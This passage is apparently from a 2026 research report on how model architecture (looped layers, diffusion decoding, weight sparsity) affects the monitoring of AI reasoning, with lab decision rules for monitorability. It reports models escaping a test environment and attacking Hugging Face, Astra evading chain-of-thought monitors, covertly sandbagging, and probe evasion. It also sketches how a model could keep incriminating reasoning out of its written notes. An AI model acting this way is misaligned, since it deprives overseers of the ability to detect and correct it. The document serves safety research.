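The design of a later DeepSeek model probably restricts which layers probes can use. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's 40 layers form two halves, and that most of the tokens in a prompt skip the full computation in the second half. While the model reads the prompt, this halves the weights used per token, from 16 billion to 8 billion. But a probe that looks for dangerous requests in the user's input, as Google's do, would probably have to read the first 20 layers, because later layers would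 not have full activations for most of the prompt. If dangerous requests were easiest to detect in a later layer, this design would make monitoring less effective.

Unlike the other models, Kimi K3 adds depth. It has 50% more layers than K2, though Kimi's model card lists the same width. This is the opposite of what Fahim and Karim recommend, but they studied much smaller models, and K3 has a feature that may make extra layers more useful. A layer can give more weight to the outputs of particular earlier layers, instead of reading a running sum of everything they have added. *Kimi K3* (2026) presents this feature as a way to improve the flow of information through the model's depth. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, writes that it lowers the loss slightly but consistently, and adds about 4% to the cost of training and 2% to the cost of running the model. So Moonshot was willing to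 spend a few percent more for a small gain in performance.

Raschka attributes most of K3's other changes to efficiency. In 69 of the 93 layers, attention keeps a summary of fixed size instead of storing keys and values for every earlier token, so the computation per token in those layers no longer rises with the length of the text. This summary also gives K3 its extra opaque depth. In November 2026, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which changed the other 24 layers so that each token attends to at most 2,048 selected positions instead of the whole text.

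Developers check whether such changes harm performance. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that also reads only a limited number of earlier tokens, examines how long a text the model can handle and whether reading fewer tokens makes its answers worse. Measurements of what happens inside the models are rarer. In many transformers, heads put much of their attention on the first token whatever it contains, a pattern called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a small change to attention reduced the share going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. K3 uses the same change in some layers, but its report gives benchmark scores and no equivalent measurements. Such a large change in activations could easily make a probe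 work better or worse.

### Whether labs consider monitoring at all

The architecture sections of the K2 and V4 reports give reasons for many details, but neither gives monitorability or interpretability as a reason. Both companies explain far smaller choices, so this is reasonable evidence that monitoring had little influence on those designs. It is not conclusive, because DeepSeek must have had some reason for choosing 61 layers and does not explain that either.

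OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish almost nothing about the shape of their largest models. Their silence is weak evidence about whether they considered monitorability, because a company that keeps its number of layers secret would also keep secret its reasons for choosing that number. OpenAI has studied how model size affects monitorability, but that research doesn't show how the company chose the shape of any model it released.

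OpenAI made a rare public statement about depth after people raised concerns about GPT-6 Astra's recurrent architecture. Sheffield and colleagues quote its chief scientist as saying that the depth of computation in its current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Outsiders can't convert this into a number of layers without knowing GPT-4's depth and how OpenAI counts it. The statement suggests that OpenAI can readily calculate such a figure and considers it relevant to the debate, but not whether the company had set a limit on depth before training Astra.

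### Models designed to be legible

Researchers have built models designed mainly to be understood, but only at a small scale. The best-known come from OpenAI, where Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights are zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). Mixture-of-experts models are also called sparse, but almost none of their weights are zero.

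Gao and colleagues used an architecture similar to GPT-2's and trained it on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, and they gradually lowered the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing the activation of each unit outside the circuit with that unit's average value.

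Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another records which type it is, and an attention head copies the type to where the quotation should close. Removing the units in a circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the model depended on them.

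Understanding a circuit also helped the researchers predict a failure. One model tracked how deeply a list was nested inside other lists by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did start closing long lists incorrectly. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. A safety team could use this knowledge to find weaknesses before an attacker did, though each of the three circuits the researchers interpreted by hand took about a day's work.

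For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller and easier to interpret but predictions worse. Making the model wider improved the tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion in total, and training still calculates an update for every one of them. They call the models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and consider them unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. This sacrifice is much larger than the 1.2% of loss or 4% of training cost that Moonshot accepted.

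*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work to single weights and finds that people can explain a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. Pythia 70M, one of the ordinary models in the comparison, has a good observability score, so a probe can extract a useful signal from a model whose individual weights are mostly hard to explain.

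A lab may get some of the benefit without giving up its preferred architecture. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with mappings between the two at every layer, so that the sparse model imitated the other's computations step by step. Researchers could study the sparse copy to learn how the original works. The results are preliminary, and a copy of a frontier model would face the same problems of scale. If the method scaled, labs could keep choosing shapes for performance and cost, and train a second model for legibility.

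## Monitoring concerns about GPT-6 Astra and DiffusionGemma

In 2026, two new models prompted public debate about how architecture affects monitoring. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once for each token. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma drafts a whole passage at once and revises it repeatedly, passing vectors from one revision to the next. Both designs let a model compute more before it produces text that a monitor can read.

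### Looped transformers and latent reasoning

An ordinary transformer sends a token's vector through its layers once and then chooses the next token. A looped transformer runs a block of its layers several times. It feeds the vector from the block's last layer back into the block's first layer, at the same position in the text, and applies the same weights again. Researchers also call this recurrent depth.

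Suppose a model has 4 layers before the block, 16 inside it and 4 after it. If it runs the block three times, each token goes through

4 + (3 × 16) + 4 = 56

layer passes, but the model stores the weights of only 24 layers. Looping therefore saves memory. It doesn't save computation on each token, because 56 passes cost about as much as an ordinary 56-layer model. It can still make answers cheaper if the extra passes let the model reach them with fewer written tokens. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, cites savings of 50% to 90% in computing power at equal performance, but doesn't name the studies behind these figures.

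The extra passes are a form of latent reasoning, which is reasoning done in vectors instead of text. A vector returning to the start of the block can hold partial results that a chain-of-thought monitor can't read. People often call such vectors "neuralese", as if they were a private language.

Raschka points out that reusing layers, as a looped model does, doesn't suppress the written chain of thought. It adds computation before each token, just as ordinary layers do. Kahn's claim that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer is therefore an overstatement. A looped model may need to write fewer reasoning steps because it does more computation between them, and Raschka notes that making an ordinary model larger has the same effect.

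### The dispute over Astra

The news site The Information reported on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. The article's main passages, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), rely on an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. This person said that the technique improved performance but would make Astra and similar models reveal less of their thinking. The article added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself.

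Many safety researchers reacted with alarm. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood Research's paper on opaque depth, said it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026) reports in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

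An incident in July helps explain why this reaction was so strong. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt, who took part in an outside investigation, said that it had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. If the models had reasoned in vectors, investigators would have had much less evidence.

Several of the experts Kahn cites were less worried about Astra than about what might follow, since other companies could copy the technique and take it further. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI itself could greatly increase the recurrence.

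Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied about four hours after the story appeared. He said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, for reasons unrelated to architecture.

The reply reassured some of the critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news very bad if true, but now described the change as only a minor increase in opaque depth. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but the risk of a slide towards many more loops seemed very serious to him. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and urged OpenAI to help set an industry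 standard, because other developers might not show the same restraint.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

In his reply, Pachocki gave a limit on depth but did not mention loops. Kahn reported that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. This amounts to confirming that OpenAI uses looping, though only in a journalist's paraphrase. Another OpenAI employee, Joshua Achiam, declined to confirm or deny the report. OpenAI promised to share more about the architecture later, but as of September it had not said how many layers Astra has, how many of them it repeats, or how often.

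The depth limit is also less informative about Astra than it first seems. The natural comparison is with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Pachocki compared Astra with GPT-4, which dates from 2023. If "within a factor of two" means anything from half to twice GPT-4's depth, Sol could be at the bottom of that range and Astra at the top, which would make Astra four times as deep as Sol. The real difference may be much smaller, but outsiders can't calculate it.

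The decline in monitorability is much better documented, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, contains detailed test results.

### How much harder Astra is to monitor

OpenAI reused the tests from its earlier study of model size. It gave the monitor the chain of thought alone, the actions and outputs alone, or all of these.

The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it saw only the chain of thought, and generally did worse on Astra when it saw everything. When it saw only the actions, it did consistently better on Astra, partly because Astra's answers more often admitted to using a hint. But some of this difference came from a test in which Astra tried to hide a violation and hid it less skillfully than Sol.

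Most of the drop in the chain-of-thought results came from Astra writing less. At the same effort setting, its reasoning was much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. In three of the test environments, the gap between the models largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length. The gap remained in two others, where OpenAI's change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers but Astra's reasoning gave a plausible justification that didn't mention the change.

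Astra can also control its written reasoning far better than earlier models. OpenAI tested this by giving models instructions about their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

OpenAI also instructed the models to misbehave without being noticed, to test whether they could use such control to hide misconduct. Astra evaded monitors more often than Sol did when the monitors read only the chain of thought. Monitors that also had access to its actions caught almost all of the sabotage, although OpenAI's production system sometimes gave a case too low a priority. Deliberate underperformance on tests was harder to detect, because a weak answer looks much the same whether or not the model was trying. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch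 Astra covertly underperforming.

Astra did not seem able to hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. OpenAI infers that the risk of evading monitoring may be largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning. Mowshowitz disputes this inference with the example of a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police read. The revolutionary can still use the notebook for train timetables while keeping the plot out of it. Similarly, a model could write out the innocent-looking parts of a plan and work out only the incriminating part without writing it down. It may therefore need to hide much less reasoning than the whole task requires.

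AISI ran its own tests, which OpenAI summarises in the card. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve half of the mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes. The equivalent figure for Sol was 3.6 minutes, a ratio of 8.6. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score. It also found Astra's reasoning more compressed than Sol's, though still generally understandable.

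Outside monitors also face an obstacle unrelated to architecture, because OpenAI gives users summaries of Astra's reasoning instead of the original text. In AISI's long cybersecurity tests, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice and drew no conclusion about the model's overall monitorability.

### Activation monitoring as a supplement

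OpenAI released Astra despite these results. It reasoned that Astra respected security and safety restrictions better than Sol, and that a model's own alignment is the main protection against misconduct, with monitoring as a further layer. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's evidence for this better behaviour came partly from reading Astra's chain of thought, so weaker monitoring also weakens that evidence.

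At the launch, Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI would need to strengthen its monitoring, possibly by extending chain-of-thought monitoring, adding activation monitoring, or getting models to write more (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) described chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether alignment holds up outside training. He proposed combining it with activation monitoring by training monitors with direct access to a network's internals.

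OpenAI's staff disagree about how well this could work. One employee, posting as roon, predicted that within a year interpretability-based monitors would do at least as well as chain-of-thought monitors. Greenblatt replied that this might happen only because written reasoning had lost nearly all its value. AISI concluded in its December 2026 report on frontier models that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, which supports the more cautious view.

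If labs come to depend on activations, they will have a stronger reason to choose architectures whose activations stay readable. Neither the system card's monitorability results nor Pachocki's essay includes a measurement of how readable Astra's activations are, so it is unclear whether the supplement would work better or worse on Astra than on Sol.

### Whether architecture caused the decline

OpenAI's formal denial is narrower than the public debate suggests. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The denial covers only that ability, and most of the drop in the monitoring tests came from shorter reasoning. Tomek Korbak, then an OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, went further and attributed the overall drop in monitorability to greater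 intelligence rather than to architecture or training pressure on the chain of thought.

The essay gives three other causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages in training, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better pretraining makes them much more capable without written reasoning steps.

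Some of the evidence fits this account well. Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, while its architecture presumably stayed the same, so the architecture alone can't explain the increase. Astra also came from OpenAI's largest training run, and OpenAI had found in earlier experiments that larger models are harder to monitor at equal capability. AISI reported in December that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. A technique reported in one model is unlikely to explain this trend entirely, although other labs may use loops without saying so.

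Mowshowitz accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. Given Astra's general ability, Mowshowitz would have expected AISI's unwritten-mathematics result to be between 5 and 9 minutes, not 30.9. Earlier OpenAI research also found that reinforcement learning reduced models' control over their reasoning, but in Astra it increased that control. Both observations suggest that something changed. Possible explanations include looping, different training data, indirect pressure on the chain of thought and, for the mathematics result, the contamination that AISI warned about.

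The explanations are hard to separate because they predict similar behaviour. Extra passes would let Astra do more computation before writing each token, which should shorten its written reasoning, but a larger or better-trained model would also write less. OpenAI reports that control over the chain of thought rises with the ability to work without one. Looping should increase that ability, so architecture could still affect control indirectly.

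OpenAI's November 2026 study of monitorability across a model's lifecycle has the same limitation when applied to Astra. It finds that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, but architecture can itself improve pretraining. If looping helped Astra predict text better, its effect would appear as part of the pretraining improvement rather than as a separate explanation. The study also reports that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps.

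Redwood Research's position is closer to OpenAI's than the first reactions to Astra might suggest. Sheffield and colleagues treat opaque serial depth as only a rough proxy for how much a model can reason without writing, and they don't claim that it predicts the results of direct monitorability tests. They are mainly concerned about designs that greatly increase depth, and a model whose depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's isn't one of them. By their measure too, other changes could easily have affected Astra more than its depth did.

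The public evidence is consistent with a modest contribution from looping on top of larger effects from scale and training, but it can't rule out a larger contribution because OpenAI has published no comparison in which only the architecture differs. The cleanest test would be to train a looped and an unlooped model on the same data until they predict text equally well, then give both the same reinforcement learning. A test needing less compute would be to run Astra itself with fewer loops, if it still works that way, and see whether its written reasoning becomes longer and more informative.

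### DiffusionGemma and readable intermediate states

DiffusionGemma has an unusual architecture, which Google DeepMind adapted from an ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B. Researchers there examined it openly, publishing an audit in June 2026 (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*).

The model writes in blocks of 256 tokens. It fills a block with random tokens, then revises every position at once, up to 48 times, although 12 to 16 rounds are usually enough. Two things pass from each round to the next. One is the current draft, which anyone can read. The other is a set of vectors, one for each position, which record the model's uncertainty about what belongs there:

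vector = sum over all tokens of (probability of the token × the token's embedding)

A token's embedding is the vector the model looks up for it. If the model gives "cat" a 70% probability and "dog" 30% at some position, the vector for that position is 0.7 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.3 times that of "dog". The model can therefore retain information about both words even though the draft shows only one.

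DiffusionGemma's opaque depth depends almost entirely on whether these vectors count as readable. Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the depth in both cases for a text of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Opaque depth (upper bound) | Ratio to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

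The larger figure assumes all 48 rounds, so the usual depth would be about a third of it, which is still about nine times the ordinary model's depth.

To find out which case applies, the researchers first tested whether the model needs all the information in the vectors. They altered each vector to carry information about only the most probable tokens. Keeping the top eight, or only those with a probability above 3%, was enough to match the original model on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so the model didn't need the rest of the information for these tasks.

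A list of tokens could still be a code, so the researchers next collected tokens from responses to 800 real user prompts and compared them with the finished text. With the 3% threshold, most tokens matched or resembled the final word at that position or one nearby. The tokens were mostly guesses at the final text, with little sign of separate reasoning. The top-eight rule gave less readable lists, because in late rounds the model is often nearly certain of one token and the other seven are arbitrary.

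The model's design helps to explain this result. Before passing on its internal state, the model converts it into token probabilities and then back into a mixture of token embeddings, which pushes the vectors towards directions that correspond to words. A looped transformer doesn't need this step, because it can pass its vector straight back to the first layer of the block. However, if researchers train a looped model to stop after different numbers of passes, its state must be convertible into a token after each pass, which may also make the state easier to read. Researchers with access to Astra's internals could apply similar tests to the vectors that pass between its loops.

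Readable snapshots don't fully show how DiffusionGemma reached its answer. An ordinary model writes in order, so each word can depend only on those before it. DiffusionGemma can use later words to revise earlier ones. In one example, it had to count the perfect squares between 400 and 800 and give the total before listing them. It first gave a wrong total, then wrote the list and corrected the total. Someone who saw only the finished text would think the model had found the correct total before writing the list.

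Even so, Engels and colleagues found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as Gemma 4 on an adapted version of OpenAI's tests. They caution that the result depends on this model's architecture and training, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make a future model's vectors more opaque. The readability tests also used ordinary tasks and prompts, and a model trying to conceal something might make more use of the information the researchers removed.

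Under Redwood's stricter definition, the higher figure would still apply to DiffusionGemma. Sheffield and colleagues do not count a sum of several token embeddings as a readable point, because a model never sees such a mixture when it learns from human text. DiffusionGemma's vectors are still mixtures after the researchers reduce them to a few tokens. A lab could use this definition to flag a design before training, then use Google DeepMind's tests to check whether the trained model is less opaque than its design allows. A lab that used only the definition would have rejected DiffusionGemma, which on the available evidence is about as easy to monitor as an ordinary model.

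### Larger steps towards latent reasoning

Some proposed designs would be much harder to defend in this way. Sheffield and colleagues point to the full-bandwidth transformer, a 2026 proposal in which the model passes activations from token to token alongside the text, so hidden computation can continue for the whole length of a response. If each token's final activations fed into the first layer at the next token, a 32-layer model writing 1,000 tokens could run a hidden chain of 32,000 layers. If the same model were instead looped twice, it could run at most 64 layers before it had to output a token.

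A full-bandwidth model could still write fluent reasoning in English, but the text would no longer be the only way information passes from one step to the next. A monitor therefore couldn't assume that an important intermediate result had to appear in the text. Pachocki says Astra is far from being such a model, but its critics feared that commercial pressure would lead labs to build one through a series of small steps.

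### What the two cases show about labs' choices

OpenAI's reported decision to limit looping is the clearest public sign that a leading lab has restricted an architectural technique to protect monitoring. The company hasn't said how much performance it gave up or how it chose the limit. It says it will not accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that alignment generalises, but it doesn't specify that limit in the system card. Monitorability therefore seems to have influenced Astra's design, though outsiders can't tell how much.

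Google DeepMind's audit of DiffusionGemma provides more evidence, though about a less capable model. The audit covered a finished system, so it doesn't show that monitorability influenced the design. But if two diffusion designs performed equally well, the audit would give a later team a reason to keep the projection that makes the intermediate vectors easier to read.

A lab fixes an ordinary transformer's depth before training, but it may be able to change a looped model's depth afterwards with a single setting, the number of loops. Huginn, an academic model with 3.5 billion weights, used an average of 32 loops in training and could make use of 64 in tests. The Ouro models ran at eight loops instead of four with the same weights, and their written reasoning became less informative on some tasks.

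More loops don't always help. Ouro's success rate barely changed between four and eight loops, and some looped models get worse when they run more loops than they did in training. Extra loops also take time and computing power on every token. But a lab that found a way to benefit from them could deepen a deployed model much faster than it could train a deeper one. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra can usefully run more loops than it does now.

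A depth figure for a looped model is therefore valid only for a particular setting, so Sheffield and colleagues calculate theirs from the planned deployment configuration as well as the architecture. Monitoring test results are also valid only for the setting tested. If a lab raised the loop count after release, the weights would stay the same, but the results in the system card would be for a shallower version of the model.

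## Ways to put monitorability into the choice, and what they cost

Measuring monitorability affects a lab's choice of architecture only if the lab has a rule for acting on the score. The obvious rules can lead to different choices. With a tie-break, the lab uses monitorability only to choose between candidates that perform equally well. A minimum score excludes every candidate below a threshold, however well it performs. With a weighted trade, the lab assigns weights to monitorability, performance and cost, and picks the candidate with the best total. With a checkpoint rule, the lab tests a model during training and can stop or change the run if the score falls.

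Pythia 1B and 1.4B are a convenient pair for testing all four. The 1B keeps Carmichael's signal (0.246, against 0.106 for the 1.4B), while the 1.4B predicts text better (a perplexity of 18.4, against 20.6 for the 1B).

### Breaking ties

A tie-break needs a performance measure, a monitorability score and a tolerance for how close two candidates' performance must be to count as equal. The lab can apply it once it has at least two candidates, either finished models or designs it has compared in small trials. A wrong monitorability score does little harm to performance, since the candidates perform about equally well, but it could give the lab false confidence in how well it can monitor the candidate it picks.

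The two Pythia models' losses differ by 0.11 nats per token, or about 4%. That gap is too large for the tie-break to apply, since Moonshot weighed gains as small as 0.5% against the extra compute they required when it chose K2's head count. A lab that otherwise cared only about prediction would therefore choose the 1.4B model.

Ties between models that differ in monitorability may also be rare when the monitor reads written reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects evidence that lower perplexity consistently makes models better at solving problems without writing out the steps. If perplexity fully determined that ability, models with equal perplexity would differ little in how much reasoning they could leave unwritten, and a tie-break would make little difference. But draganover adds that architectural improvements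 can raise the ability further, so a tie-break could still count against a looped design that predicted text only as well as an ordinary one.

### Requiring a minimum score

Under this rule, the lab sets a threshold in advance and measures every finished candidate against it. With Carmichael's healthy threshold of 0.21, the 1B model passes and the 1.4B model fails, so the lab must choose the 1B, even though it predicts worse. The choice would be the same if the 1.4B were far better, because performance doesn't count on either side of the threshold.

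If a model's monitorability score is wrongly low, the lab discards a usable model, and if it is wrongly high, the lab deploys a model it wrongly believes it can monitor. Carmichael's measure can easily give a score that is too low, since the smallest Qwen model would fail if its probe were trained on too little text.

The lab also has to decide what to do if no model passes. If it has only one finished frontier model, it could train another, release the model only for uses that need little monitoring, or waive the rule. Labs that monitor written reasoning may often face this choice, because OpenAI concluded in a November 2026 study that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent. If so, a fixed minimum would eventually exclude every more capable model and so limit capability. Some people would welcome that limit, but a lab should know that it is adopting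 one.

### Trading monitorability against performance

A weighted trade gives each candidate a single value:

value = −loss + λ × monitorability score − μ × running cost

Here λ is the loss, in nats, that the lab would accept for one more unit of the score, and μ does the same for cost. The lab needs all three quantities for every candidate, preferably before it commits to a full-size run. If we ignore cost, the 1B wins when

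λ > 0.113 / (0.246 − 0.106) ≈ 0.81

or, put differently, when the lab would accept 0.008 nats of extra loss for each 0.01 of observability. Counting the running cost lowers that bar, because the 1B needs about 30% less compute per token.

Nothing published supports setting λ so high for this signal. Carmichael's probe caught almost the same share of extra errors on a collapsed Llama model as on a healthy Qwen model, so a lab that set λ from that comparison would put it close to zero and choose the 1.4B model. A much higher λ could be reasonable for a signal that reliably revealed sabotage.

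An error in the score shifts the comparison by λ times the error. If λ is 1, an error of 0.03 shifts it by 0.03 nats, which is 1% of a loss of 3 nats and about as large as the differences Moonshot weighed for K2. The 1B model's score moved by 0.04 between its last two measured checkpoints, so a lab would need a more stable measurement before using the score for choices this close.

OpenAI's "monitorability tax" is the price in a trade of this kind, but the company gives no exchange rate.

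### Checking during training

Labs save checkpoints anyway, so they can measure monitorability long before a run ends. To act on the results, they need a threshold, a schedule of measurements and someone with the authority to interrupt an expensive run. If the score is wrongly low, the lab may discard a good model. If it is wrongly high, the run continues as it would have without the check, and the lab may still find the problem when it tests the finished model.

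For the Pythia pair, stopping at the first score of 0.15 or less would have ended both runs at step 16,000, including the one that later recovered. Waiting for two low scores in a row would have stopped the 1.4B at step 32,000 and let the 1B finish. But it is easy to devise a successful rule after seeing the scores. The 1.4B was back in the healthy range at step 64,000, so the same rule with a different schedule of checks might not have stopped it.

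The lab could also return to an earlier checkpoint, which Korbak and colleagues suggest developers might prefer if monitorability degrades during training. For Pythia, a third option is therefore the 1.4B model at step 64,000, which has the same perplexity as the finished 1B and a healthy score of 0.214. It took about 37% less compute to train than the 1B, estimated by multiplying weights by training tokens, but needs 40% more compute to run. The lab would normally lower the learning rate before releasing such a checkpoint, and nobody has tested whether the signal would remain afterward.

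### What measurements and extra candidates cost

Measuring a finished model takes very little compute. Running a model forward takes about two floating-point operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. With *N* weights in use per token, a width of *d*, *D* training tokens and Carmichael's usual 350 probe tokens per dimension:

measuring / training ≈ (2*N* × 350*d*) / (6*N* × *D*) ≈ 117*d* / *D*

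The number of weights cancels out of the ratio. For Pythia 1.4B, which has a width of 2,048 and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the ratio is about 8 in 10 million. The formula leaves out the text used to test the probes and the training of the probes, but linear probes are so small that this hardly changes the result. Carmichael says one data-centre GPU can reproduce the study's full results in hours to days.

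Tests of written reasoning take more compute because the model has to generate text. Suppose a lab uses 24 test environments with 500 questions each, asks every question with and without a hint, and samples four 5,000-token answers each time. The model would generate 480 million tokens. The table compares the compute used for testing with that of a training run like the one for Kimi K2, which has a width of 7,168 and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

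| Work | Share of the compute for one full training run |
|---|---|
| Probe measurement on the finished model | 0.000005% |
| The same measurement at ten checkpoints | 0.00005% |
| Generating answers for the written-reasoning tests | 0.001% |
| 30 small trials, each as large as the largest that Moonshot used to choose K2's heads | 0.9% |
| One more full-size candidate | 100% |

Thirty small trials would cover three architectures under two training recipes, with five runs of each combination. Together they would cost about 1% as much as the main run, less than the 4% of training cost that Raschka estimates for a single architectural feature of Kimi K3. A lab could easily afford them, but they would be useful only if their results held for the full-size model.

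If they don't, the lab has to train full-size models and reject those that fail. When a share *p* of candidates passes the minimum, the lab must train 1/*p* candidates on average to get one that passes. Six of the nine Pythia models pass. If that rate held for new designs, a lab would train 1.5 models per success and spend 50% more than on a single run. If reliable checks let the lab identify and stop each failing run by step 32,000 of 143,000, failures would add only about 11%.

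### Whether small trials can predict a large model

Collapse has no simple relationship to depth or head count, and a shape that collapses under one recipe can be healthy under another. Small trials could therefore mislead a lab about its large model. As a crude test of this, the table uses Carmichael's scores to compare two ways of predicting whether a model will be healthy or collapsed: assuming it will match the next smaller model in its family, and guessing that every model will be healthy.

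| Family | Predictions | Right using the next smaller model | Right guessing "healthy" every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 12 | 13 |

The smaller model does slightly worse than the blind guess, even though each step up in size at most roughly triples the number of weights. The jump from Moonshot's trials to K2 was far larger. Carmichael's largest model has 32 billion weights, so there is no evidence on whether the signal persists at frontier scale.

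A lab could design better trials by shrinking only the model's width, which might preserve whatever causes the problem. Pythia 410M has the same depth and head count as the 1.4B but half the width, and it did predict the larger model's collapse. But this is only one case, and a full-size run would also differ from the trial in learning rate and length of training. Before relying on such trials, a lab would need to show that they predict the scores of several large models it has already trained.

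Without reliable predictions of monitorability, labs can apply a tie-break or a minimum only to finished models. Labs seldom train two frontier models for the same purpose, so a tie-break would mostly help with smaller choices, such as which checkpoint or post-trained version to release. A minimum would become a test that a model must pass before release. A weighted trade couldn't guide the choice of architecture, because the lab wouldn't know the monitorability score when it had to choose. The lack of predictions affects checkpoint rules least, since they rely on measurements from the large run itself, but by then the lab has paid for part of that run.

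Opaque serial depth avoids this problem because a lab can calculate it from a design before training anything. The lab could set a maximum depth, prefer the shallower of two equally good designs, or penalize added depth. It would still have to decide how important depth is.

### Whether labs would end up gaming the score

A common objection to any such rule is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. How much this matters depends on how strongly the lab optimises. Suppose that 1 training run in 1,000 produces a model that scores well while hiding what a monitor needs to see. If a lab trains four models and keeps the highest scorer, the chance that it keeps such a model is at most 4 in 1,000, because at least one of the four would have to be of that kind. Choosing the best of *k* candidates can multiply the probability of any outcome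 by at most *k*. This is log₂*k* bits of selection, or two bits for four candidates.

Training on the score has no such limit. Every step adjusts billions of weights in whatever direction improves the score, so a rare way of cheating can become the usual result. In the ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments, models learned to evade frozen probes within 50 steps.

Selection adds up over successive decisions. A lab that picked the best of four options ten times would apply up to 20 bits of selection, enough to make a one-in-a-million outcome likely. Random variation also inflates the winner's score. If eight equally readable models had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.02, the highest score would on average be about 0.03 too high. Measuring the winner again with new probes and new text would correct the part of this overestimate due to measurement error.

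Matt MacDermott argues for keeping tests out of training in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum. In his example, only 10% of a lab's training ideas produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. If the lab trains its model to pass the test, the chance that a passing model is aligned probably stays near 10%. If the lab instead discards every model that fails and tries another idea, it can expect 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models to pass out of every 100, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

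Only 18% of the models pass, so the lab would have to train between five and six on average to get this improvement. The method also depends on a good test and enough good ideas. In the post's own example, where only 1% of models are aligned and these are only twice as likely to pass, testing raises the chance that the chosen model is aligned to just 2%.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply on the same forum, disputes the general lesson. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* starts from the same rule of probability:

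odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

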